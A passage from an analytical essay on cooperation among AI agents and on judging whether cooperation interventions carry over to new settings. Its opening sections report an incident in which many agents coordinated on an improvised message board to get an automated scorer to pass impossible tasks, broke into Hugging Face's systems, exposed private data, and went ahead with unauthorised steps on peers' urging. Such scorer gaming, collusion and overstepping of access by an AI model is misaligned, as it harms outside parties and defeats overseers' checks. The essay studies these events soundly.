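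Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents with these tasks therefore had a common interest in getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They hoped to find information about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems.

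The agents divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The agents also invented personal mailboxes and signals for pausing or vetoing an action. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, they invented a way to sign messages. When an agent asked whether it should email an outsider for access to some data, another vetoed the idea and the first dropped it. Coordination also failed at times. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

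Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents free-riding by using the others' discoveries while working only on their own task, though agents did prefer work that also helped them. Some agents took risks from which they could gain nothing. They arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after they had submitted their own work and could no longer use it themselves. Other agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their task. Some tried to recruit volunteers who had little working time left.

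The agents believed these sacrifices were smaller than they seem. Many volunteers had seen an answer they weren't supposed to have, and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." An agent with nothing left to lose is hardly in a social dilemma. But the scorer made no such check, so some of them gave up a real chance of passing. Others were less willing. The agent that first proposed sending reports after submission removed its own reporting script minutes before it finished, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

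Reciprocity, which sustains cooperation in most of the models described earlier, explains little of this. An agent that is about to stop running has no later rounds in which others could reward or punish it, and very few of the messages were explicit trades.

The measures of cooperation also give different results. Participation was high, but the agents' joint payoff didn't rise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that their scores didn't improve. Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, lost some private data. Less cooperation among the agents would have been better for an outsider like Hugging Face.

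Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read it all themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They warn that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The number of messages is therefore more certain than any account of why the agents in the incident sent them.

### Why some agents sacrificed their own chances

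Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University who studies cooperation, has suggested three explanations, according to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). He stresses that they are hypotheses. The predictions in the table follow from his explanations, but he did not make them himself.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness: developers train models to be helpful, so they give in to persistent peers | Agents make sacrifices mainly when others ask, and more often under pressure |
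| Human examples: the training data contain many accounts of solidarity and self-sacrifice | Models already behave this way before any training with other agents, and changing the examples changes the behavior |
| Multi-agent training: models have learned from rewards for a shared objective | The behavior grows during such training and is weaker in models that never had it |

Some episodes suggest that agents cooperate because they are agreeable. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, and it apparently decided to go ahead. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because an action seemed unauthorised, then continued when another agent told it to. But agreeableness can't explain why many agents shared discoveries without being asked, or why other agents started asking for sacrifices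 on the group's behalf.

The agents' use of words such as "fairness" and "altruistic" in their written reasoning is weak evidence for the second explanation, because a model that learned language from human text would probably use these words whatever the cause of its behavior. The experiment by Tice and colleagues makes an effect of pretraining data plausible, but OpenAI's test did not compare versions of a model trained on different text.

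OpenAI's account, like that of its researcher Noam Brown, is closest to the third explanation. The company believes unauthorised collaboration began when its models carried habits from multi-agent training over to other situations. When it reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, it found that serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should have kept separate, had risen sharply, although the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant.

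This trend fits the explanation but could have other causes, because cheating and attempts to get around restrictions also rose during training. OpenAI also says that training reinforced improvised collaboration once it appeared. That could happen without any shared reward, since an agent that gets an answer from a stranger may earn more reward for itself and so learn to look for messages. However, individual rewards would explain asking for help better than giving it.

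Self-interest may also explain much of the joint effort. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents expected to benefit from the attack they joined, and Rubin's explanations are needed mainly for the smaller number that took risks for others.

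The incident doesn't show which explanation is right because the possible causes occurred together. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, and there was no otherwise identical version without one part of the training to compare it with. The causes may also have combined, with multi-agent training teaching the model to look for partners and agreeableness making it give in to them.

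Experiments could separate these effects. Researchers could test agreeableness by giving agents a message board that contains useful information but no requests, and seeing whether they still take risks for others. They could test multi-agent training by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether they had it. Outsiders cannot do this with the main model because OpenAI has closed off access to it. METR's agreement with the company also excluded the question of how the behavior arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to trace such behavior to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

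### Why cases don't give a rate

Estimating how often agents cooperate requires knowing how many could have done so and didn't. More than 90% of 533 agents quickly joined the attack, but Wijk and colleagues counted only agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, which excludes those that looked at the board and left soon afterwards. OpenAI quotes some agents that refused to take part because they considered the activity unethical, but doesn't say how many refused.

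The share of all launched agents that took part in the exchange of messages would be 6% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 2% if it launched 60,000. This share isn't a very useful measure of cooperation, because many of the other agents may never have found the board, in which case they neither cooperated nor refused. The 95% share also doesn't show that the internal model was more cooperative than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the published figures don't include how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

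Even a complete count of agents would describe mostly one group, so it would have the same weakness as the single runs of Emergence World. Some evidence suggests that this group wasn't unique. Agents had already used a message board during training in May and June. OpenAI erased it in early July while repairing the system, and new agents set up another within days. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. But these are all cases where agents did communicate, and there is no count of groups that could have communicated but didn't.

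Harmful cases are also more likely to become known. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board, but the full investigation began only in July, after agents had broken into other systems. If the agents had only exchanged harmless tips, the public might never have heard of them. Incident databases don't correct for this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that reporting to them is voluntary and that they don't systematically record the information needed to identify causes, such as an agent's written reasoning.

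A made-up example shows how much selective publication could distort the picture. Suppose that 1,000 groups of agents have a chance to cooperate, 100 of them do, and 10 of those harm outsiders. If investigators publish 8 of the harmful cases and 2 of the 90 harmless ones, all the published groups cooperated and 80% of them caused harm. Of all 1,000 groups, only 10% cooperated, and only 10% of those caused harm.

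The petrol-station study is less affected by this problem because it includes stations that didn't adopt the software and markets where margins didn't rise. A comparable study of AI agents would need records of every run in which agents could have communicated, including runs where nothing happened. It would also have to cover the conditions in which customers use the agents. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. Rates measured in tests can therefore differ greatly from rates in ordinary use, though this example concerns break-ins rather than cooperation.

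## How to judge an estimate when the mechanism is not understood

A designer may have to decide whether to use an intervention before anyone knows why it works. Suppose it raises cooperation from 20% to 80% in tests. That estimate could be misleading because there were too few runs, the runs were too similar, or agents behave differently outside the test. Repeating the same test helps only if there were too few runs.

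### How much a few runs can show

If ten training runs all end in cooperation, the true rate may still be well below 100%. Suppose each run independently ends in cooperation with probability p. The chance that all ten do is then p¹⁰, which is less than 5% when p is below about 0.74. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the true rate is therefore about 74%.

| Cooperative runs | Observed rate | 95% lower bound |
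|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 37% |
| 6 of 8 | 75% | 40% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 100% | 95% |

Piche and colleagues succeeded with Advantage Alignment in six of eight runs, so the method's true success rate in that setting could be as low as 40%. All three runs on Olmo 3 broke down, but the success rate there could still be as high as 63%, since a method that works 60% of the time would fail three times in a row in about 6% of cases.

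A few runs can show that an intervention makes some difference. Suppose ten runs with the intervention all end in cooperation and ten runs without it all end in defection. If the intervention did nothing, every way of dividing the 20 results into two groups of ten would be equally likely, and only one of the 184,756 divisions puts all the cooperative runs in the intervention group. The size of the effect is much less certain. The true rate of cooperation could be as low as 74% with the intervention and as high as 26% without it, a rise of 48 points instead of the observed 100.

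These calculations assume that the researchers chose their measure before they saw the results. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) discusses a trial that randomly divided 3,393 former hospital patients into two groups in 2000, years after their illness, and had someone pray for one of the groups. The patients in that group turned out to have had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. But mortality, the main outcome, was no better, and it was unclear whether the researchers had specified the other two outcomes in advance. If researchers test 20 unrelated measures of an intervention that does nothing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level. Researchers studying cooperation can choose from many measures, including first-round moves, last-round moves, joint payoff and the payoff of the worst-off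 player.

For agents already in use, nobody can calculate such bounds without knowing how many groups could have cooperated and didn't.

### What counts as a repeat

A thousand games with one model still test only that model. Suppose cooperation rates vary across models with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A thousand games would measure one model's rate to within about 3 points, but that rate could still be 40 points away from the average for all models. Playing 100 games with each of seven models would take only 700 games and would estimate that average to within about 19 points.

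What researchers need to repeat depends on what they want to know.

| Question | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Would the same set-up lead to cooperation again? | Training runs with new seeds |
| Would the intervention work on another model? | The whole experiment, on other model lineages |
| Would it work in another kind of dilemma? | The whole experiment, in other games |
| Would a large group of these agents stay cooperative? | Whole groups, each from a fresh start |

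New seeds vary the starting point only within the range the researchers chose, so even a hundred seeds might miss starting points from which agents learn to defect. Testing more games of the same kind can also mislead, since some of the changes *CoopShift* found in one-shot games reversed in repeated play.

Suppose an intervention is predicted to raise cooperation, and does so in six of seven model lineages. A sign test gives the probability of at least six rises if rises and falls were equally likely. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns of rises and falls, and eight of them contain at least six rises, so the probability is 8/128 = 0.0625, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. If cooperation rose in all seven, the probability would be 1/128, or about 0.008. Thousands of extra games within each lineage would make each rise or fall more certain, but would not change these probabilities.

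The test also treats the lineages as independent, although developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. If the seven lineages provided only three independent results, even complete agreement would occur by chance with probability 1/8.

### Whether an intervention needs a known mechanism

None of these repeats shows whether a result will hold in the target setting. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes a nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that provided food, health care and advice to mothers and young children. Severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children under two, and a second phase was similarly successful. A program in Bangladesh modelled on it had little or no effect. Families there often replaced the child's ordinary meals with the extra food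 and gave what they saved to other relatives. The advice was aimed at mothers, but men did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household. A larger trial in Tamil Nadu would have given a more precise estimate of the effect there, but it would not have revealed these problems in Bangladesh.

Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much it matters whether anyone knows how a treatment works. Howick argues that well-controlled trials are often enough to show that a treatment is effective. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand general anesthesia. Waiting for an explanation can also do harm. Ignaz Semmelweis showed that antiseptic procedures reduced deadly infections after childbirth, but other doctors rejected his findings, arguably because they had no germ theory of disease to explain them.

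Plausible mechanisms can also be wrong. After a heart attack, extra heartbeats are associated with sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs that suppress these beats. In a randomized trial that Howick and colleagues describe, 4.5% of patients who took either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest within ten months, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo.

*Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (Russo and Williamson, 2007) takes the opposing view that a causal claim requires evidence of a mechanism as well as a correlation, because a correlation can have other causes, such as chance, bias or a third factor that affects both variables. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson, 2019) gives the example of two large studies that found a correlation between heavy mobile phone use and certain cancers. Because there was only weak evidence of a mechanism,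 the International Agency for Research on Cancer considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, though it did not rule out a causal link.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Williamson requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details, and accepts that trials alone can sometimes provide this evidence. *Mechanistic evidence* (Illari, 2011) argues that Russo and Williamson's thesis is ambiguous and that only its weaker versions are worth supporting. But *Precis of Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences* (Shan and Williamson, 2025) also applies the requirement to the social sciences, where the subjects respond to one another, as learning agents do.

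In a simulation, there is less reason to doubt that the intervention caused the change, because researchers can run an exact ablation, which no doctor can do with a patient. Weis and colleagues don't need a complete theory to show that varied partners raised cooperation in their game. The disagreement about mechanisms matters much more for anyone applying that result elsewhere.

In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, Deaton and Cartwright (2017) say that the public and some researchers trust randomized trials too much. In a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, they argue that a chain of evidence is only as strong as its weakest link, so a trial's rigor does nothing to support a policy if the two are connected only by a vague claim that their situations are similar.

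### The extrapolator's circle

One way to justify applying a result to a new setting is to show that it matches the original setting in every respect that affects the outcome. But this requires knowing what affects the outcome in the new setting, and anyone who knew that would hardly need the original test. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle, as Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

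Steel proposes comparing only the stages of the process that are most likely to differ. Aflatoxins, a group of toxic compounds, cause cancer in rats but not in mice, and researchers could not ethically test them on people. Instead, they compared how the three species break the compounds down. The first stage was similar in all three. In the second, mice neutralized the poison very effectively, whereas rats and humans did not. The researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing the whole process in people.

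The same method could help with Weis and colleagues' explanation of why varied partners lead to cooperation, which has three stages.

| Stage in small neural networks | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| An agent adapts to its co-player within a game | Models do respond to past moves, but often cooperate less as the visible history grows |
| Another agent learns to extort it | New learners exploited GPT-OSS-120B, partly by making false claims about the rules |
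| Two extorters push each other into cooperation | Piche and colleagues did not train two such exploiters against each other |

The first two stages therefore seem to have counterparts in language models, but the counterparts work differently. The small networks learned to switch to the best reply, whereas *CoopShift*'s models reacted to past behavior even when told it was the last round. A learner that lies about the rules is also not necessarily shaping its co-player's later moves. This comparison gives a designer a reason to test the final stage before paying for a large training run.

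If a mechanism is similar in two groups, a finding in one can justify a conclusion about the other without a direct test. According to Williamson, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had no suitable human studies of benzo[a]pyrene, but classified it as a cause of cancer in people because it knew the mechanism in animals and had excellent evidence that humans shared it. D-limonene causes cancer in male rats, but the process involves a protein found only in male rats, so the agency did not extend the finding to humans.

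Even a shared mechanism may have no effect if something else counteracts it. In the early 20th century, Nikolai Anitschkow showed that cholesterol in the diet damages rabbits' arteries. Humans have the same mechanism, but rats and some other animals did not show the effect. Those animals may have had a second mechanism that cancelled it out, and humans could have had one too. A language model may likewise learn to reciprocate from varied partners but not do so because its post-training makes it agree to whatever a persistent co-player asks.

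Howick and colleagues object to relying on mechanisms because knowledge of them is usually incomplete, often comes from laboratory conditions that don't apply elsewhere, and can fail to predict paradoxical effects. They also doubt that Steel fully escapes the circle, but accept that good knowledge of mechanisms can reduce the problem.

An intervention can also change the setting it was designed for. Trott recounts one of Steel's examples, an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year. Villagers were better off at first. But the first crop now had to be harvested quickly to make room for the second, so landowners rented harvesting machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbors. A correct account of the village before the project would not have been enough to predict this. If cooperative agents became common, their success could similarly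 give owners of other agents a reason to build ones that exploit them.

### When an effect can be transported

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out mathematically when researchers can calculate an effect in a place where they have not run the experiment. They call this transporting the effect. In their simplest example, a randomized trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and New York's population is older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the effect in New York is

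P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z),

where the sum runs over the age groups z. Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that the experimenters set the treatment to x, P refers to Los Angeles and P\* to New York. The formula takes the result for each age group from the trial and weights it by that group's share of New York's population.

The same calculation works for agents if z stands for the kind of co-player. The figures in this table are invented.

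| Kind of co-player | Rise in cooperation in tests | Share of co-players in tests | Share of co-players in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocates | 70 points | 80% | 20% |
| Ignores past moves | 30 points | 10% | 50% |
| Exploits whenever it can | 10 points | 10% | 30% |

In tests, the average rise is 0.8 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 60 points. In use, it is 0.2 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 32 points. The designer can estimate the average rise in use without knowing why the intervention works, but only if several conditions hold.

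The intervention must have the same effect on each kind of co-player in both settings. This may be false if the categories only stand in for what the effect depends on. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. The estimate needs adjusting if New Yorkers' language skills differ because they are older, but not if they differ because New Yorkers learn the language at a different age. The data on language skills look the same either way. A designer who grouped co-players by model size would face the same problem if the effect depended on their post-training.

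The estimate also assumes that the intervention leaves the mix of co-players unchanged. An agent that learns to avoid defectors will meet fewer of them, so the designer would need to know the mix after the intervention. Nobody can measure that mix for co-players that don't exist yet. The best a designer can do is repeat the calculation for several plausible mixes and see how much the answer changes.

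To keep track of such assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and mark every point where the two settings may differ. Leaving a point unmarked means assuming the process there is the same in both. If every point is marked, the experiment provides no information about the target setting. Their result lies between the two positions on mechanisms. A designer needs to know how the settings differ and which differences change the effect, but not everything that happens between the intervention and the outcome.

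### What partial knowledge adds

An ablation can identify a condition that the target setting must also meet, and a designer can use this information without knowing why the condition matters. Weis and colleagues' agents stopped cooperating when they knew whom they faced, so the method might not work in a marketplace that labels every agent with its developer's name.

Testing an intervention at several strengths shows how much room for error there is. Medical researchers call this measuring a dose-response relationship. In the earlier population of tit-for-tat players and defectors, a test that started just above the threshold for cooperation would look like a success, but a slightly different starting mix in actual use could prevent cooperation. Suppose agents cooperate 20% of the time when trained without varied partners, 22% when varied partners make up 10% of their training, 75% when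 they make up 25%, and 80% when they make up 50%. A designer who chooses 50% can lose half of the dose and still get most of the benefit, but at 25% the same proportional loss would remove most of the benefit.

The pattern may not continue beyond the tested doses, because in one case cooperation among Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners fell at the highest discount factor.

A prediction made before the test adds more than an explanation found afterwards. Suppose a designer thinks an explanation has a 30% chance of being right. It predicts a result that should occur 90% of the time if the explanation is right, and 30% of the time otherwise. If the result occurs, the chance that the explanation is right rises to

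(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 56%.

If the predicted result doesn't occur, the chance that the explanation is right falls from 30% to about 6%. But if researchers would have adjusted the explanation to fit any result, the result is equally likely whether the explanation is right or wrong, so the chance should stay at 30%.

Researchers can also look for changes that the intervention should not cause. Several studies had found that women who took hormone replacement therapy were less likely to die of heart disease, and a plausible mechanism could explain this. Howick points out that women who took the hormones were also less likely to be murdered. Hormones don't prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. A randomized trial later found that the therapy probably increased the risk of heart disease, at least in women over 60. For agents, researchers could use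 matching pennies, a game in which neither player can gain from cooperation. If training for cooperation changes play there too, it may have made the agents more random or more passive, rather than more cooperative.

### Weighing an estimate by the chance that its argument is sound

Partial knowledge leaves some chance that the argument for an estimate is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a rule for taking that chance into account. Let X be the event of interest and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

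P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

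Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail. Its theory may be inadequate, its model may leave out something important, or its calculations may contain a mistake. As examples of calculation mistakes, they cite a spacecraft lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric, and a sample of papers from two leading journals in which about 11% of the statistical results had errors.

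The same division applies to an experiment on cooperation. The theory might be that agents learn from rewards, and the model might be a two-player game that stands in for a marketplace of agents. The calculation includes the code and the statistics. A designer might consider the theory 90% likely to be adequate, the model 50% likely given the theory, and the calculation 95% likely to be correct. The argument would then be sound with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 43%. Most of the doubt comes from the model, so checking the code again would do little to reduce it.

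A second argument helps if it can fail only for different reasons than the first. If each of two independent arguments has a 40% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 16%. Two papers that use the same game aren't independent, because both may fail if the game is a poor model.

Ord and colleagues say their correction matters mainly for extreme probabilities, because a small chance of error would move a 10% estimate only to about 10.001%. But they have in mind arguments that are almost certainly sound. When an experiment on simple agents has less than a 50% chance of applying to the target setting, the correction is large even for a moderate estimate such as 80%.

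### A worked estimate

In the example at the start, tests show cooperation rising from 20% to 80%. Suppose the agents would also cooperate 20% of the time in the target setting without the intervention. A designer gives a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.3 to the possibility that the effect carries over in full, 0.6 to its having no effect, and 0.1 to a fall in cooperation to 10%. The expected rate is then

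0.3 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%.

The expected gain is 17 points, compared with 60 in the tests. This calculation uses Ord and colleagues' rule, but splits the chance that the argument fails into the chance that the intervention has no effect and the chance that it does harm.

| Full carry-over | No effect | Fall to 10% | Expected rate | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 61% | 41 points |
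| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 49% | 29 points |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 37% | 17 points |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 25% | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 23% | 3 points |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 19% | −1 point |

The expected gain is 60 times the credence in full carry-over, minus 10 times the credence in a fall. It is positive as long as a fall is less than six times as likely as full carry-over. The threshold is this high because the possible harm in this example is small. If the intervention could expose its users to large losses, the designer would have to count those separately from the cooperation rate.

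Researchers can also use the formula to judge which research would be most useful. If more runs revealed that the rate in tests was 90% instead of 80%, the expected gain would rise by only 3 points. It would rise by 12 points if new evidence raised the credence in full carry-over from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowered the credence in no effect by the same amount. At this stage, a small experiment in a more realistic setting is probably more useful than many repeats of the original one.

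The expected cooperation rate of 37% is an average over three cases, in which the rate is 80%, 20% or 10%. If many customers use the same model, most of them may get the same result. An owner who can tolerate a bad average but not widespread failure should therefore look at the separate cases as well as the expected rate.

### One number or a range

The credences are the weakest part of this calculation. The best basis for them would be a record of how often similar interventions had carried over to new settings, but there are few examples and their results are mixed. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning carried over to other games, but Advantage Alignment failed on Olmo 3 and several Concordia agents did much worse in the final test. These cases don't justify a credence of 0.3 or any other specific number.

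Some people therefore prefer a range. Suppose a group of experts agrees only that the credence in full carry-over lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the credence in a fall between 0 and 0.2. The expected gain is then between 4 and 30 points. Without resolving their disagreement, the experts can recommend the intervention if a gain of 3 points would justify it, or reject it if it would need to gain 40. If it would need to gain 15, the range doesn't settle the matter, and a single figure of 17 would have hidden this.

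The argument for giving a single number is that someone has to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with those of the space shuttle *Challenger*, points out that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and have to come from experts' qualitative judgments. When doing nothing is also a choice, decision-makers have to work with these probabilities. A designer who adopts the intervention when it needs a gain of 15 points to be worthwhile is acting as if the expected gain were higher than 15 points, even if nobody has written down an estimate.

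It therefore makes sense to give both a range and the credence at which the decision would change. If the required gain is 15 points and the credence in a fall is 0.1, the decision changes at a credence of 0.27 in full carry-over. Experts may agree more easily on whether the true figure is above or below 0.27 than on the figure itself.

### Would capable agents have cooperated anyway?

The estimate so far assumes that the cooperation rate in the target setting would be 20% without the intervention. That may be true of today's agents but not of the ones used there later. Researchers who work on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems raise the same concern about their own field. Conflict is costly, so highly capable agents might find ways to avoid it without help, and work on the problem would then change little.

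The next table uses the same credences, on the assumption that full carry-over always results in a cooperation rate of 80% and that a harmful intervention always lowers the rate by 10 points.

| Cooperation without the intervention | Expected rate with it | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 17 points |
| 50% | 58% | 8 points |
| 80% | 79% | −1 point |

If capable agents would cooperate 80% of the time anyway, the intervention has nothing to add and can only do harm.

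Greater capability removes some causes of conflict but not others. Two agents may fight because neither can prove how strong it is or commit to keeping a promise. More capable agents might be able to do both, though they may come under pressure to act before they have a way to do so. Conflict can also arise because agents fail to coordinate or want to harm each other, and in those cases being able to make credible promises is not enough.

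Making each agent do what its owner wants might also prevent many conflicts that none of the owners want. Separate work on cooperation would still matter if agents could commit to a disastrous bargaining position before their owners could object. It could also matter if agents failed to follow their owners' wishes, since it might still be possible to avoid training them to be spiteful.

The experiments on language models don't support a general forecast in either direction. In Affonso's tests, cooperation fell from version to version in one developer's models and rose in another's. The models in *CoopEval* cooperated far more with enforceable contracts than without them, so how much capable agents would cooperate anyway may depend on whether anyone enforces their agreements.

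Researchers can keep the comparison up to date by testing each new model with and without the intervention at the same time. If they used an old baseline, they would attribute to the intervention any improvement or decline that came from the new model. Even an up-to-date laboratory comparison measures the baseline only under laboratory conditions. If deployed agents can use contracts or reputations that the experiment left out, researchers need to give both versions of the agent access to them.

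### A checklist

- How many independent runs were there, and what is the lower bound on the success rate?
- Did the researchers choose the measure and the settings before they saw the results?
- Did they repeat games, training runs, models or whole groups of agents, and which of these does the decision depend on?
- Which ingredients did the effect need in ablations, and does the target setting have them?
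- How else does the target setting differ from the test, and which differences could change the effect?
- Did anyone predict the result in advance, and what result would have counted against the explanation?
- How likely are full carry-over, no effect and harm, and at what credence would the decision change?
- How much would the same agents cooperate in the target setting without the intervention?
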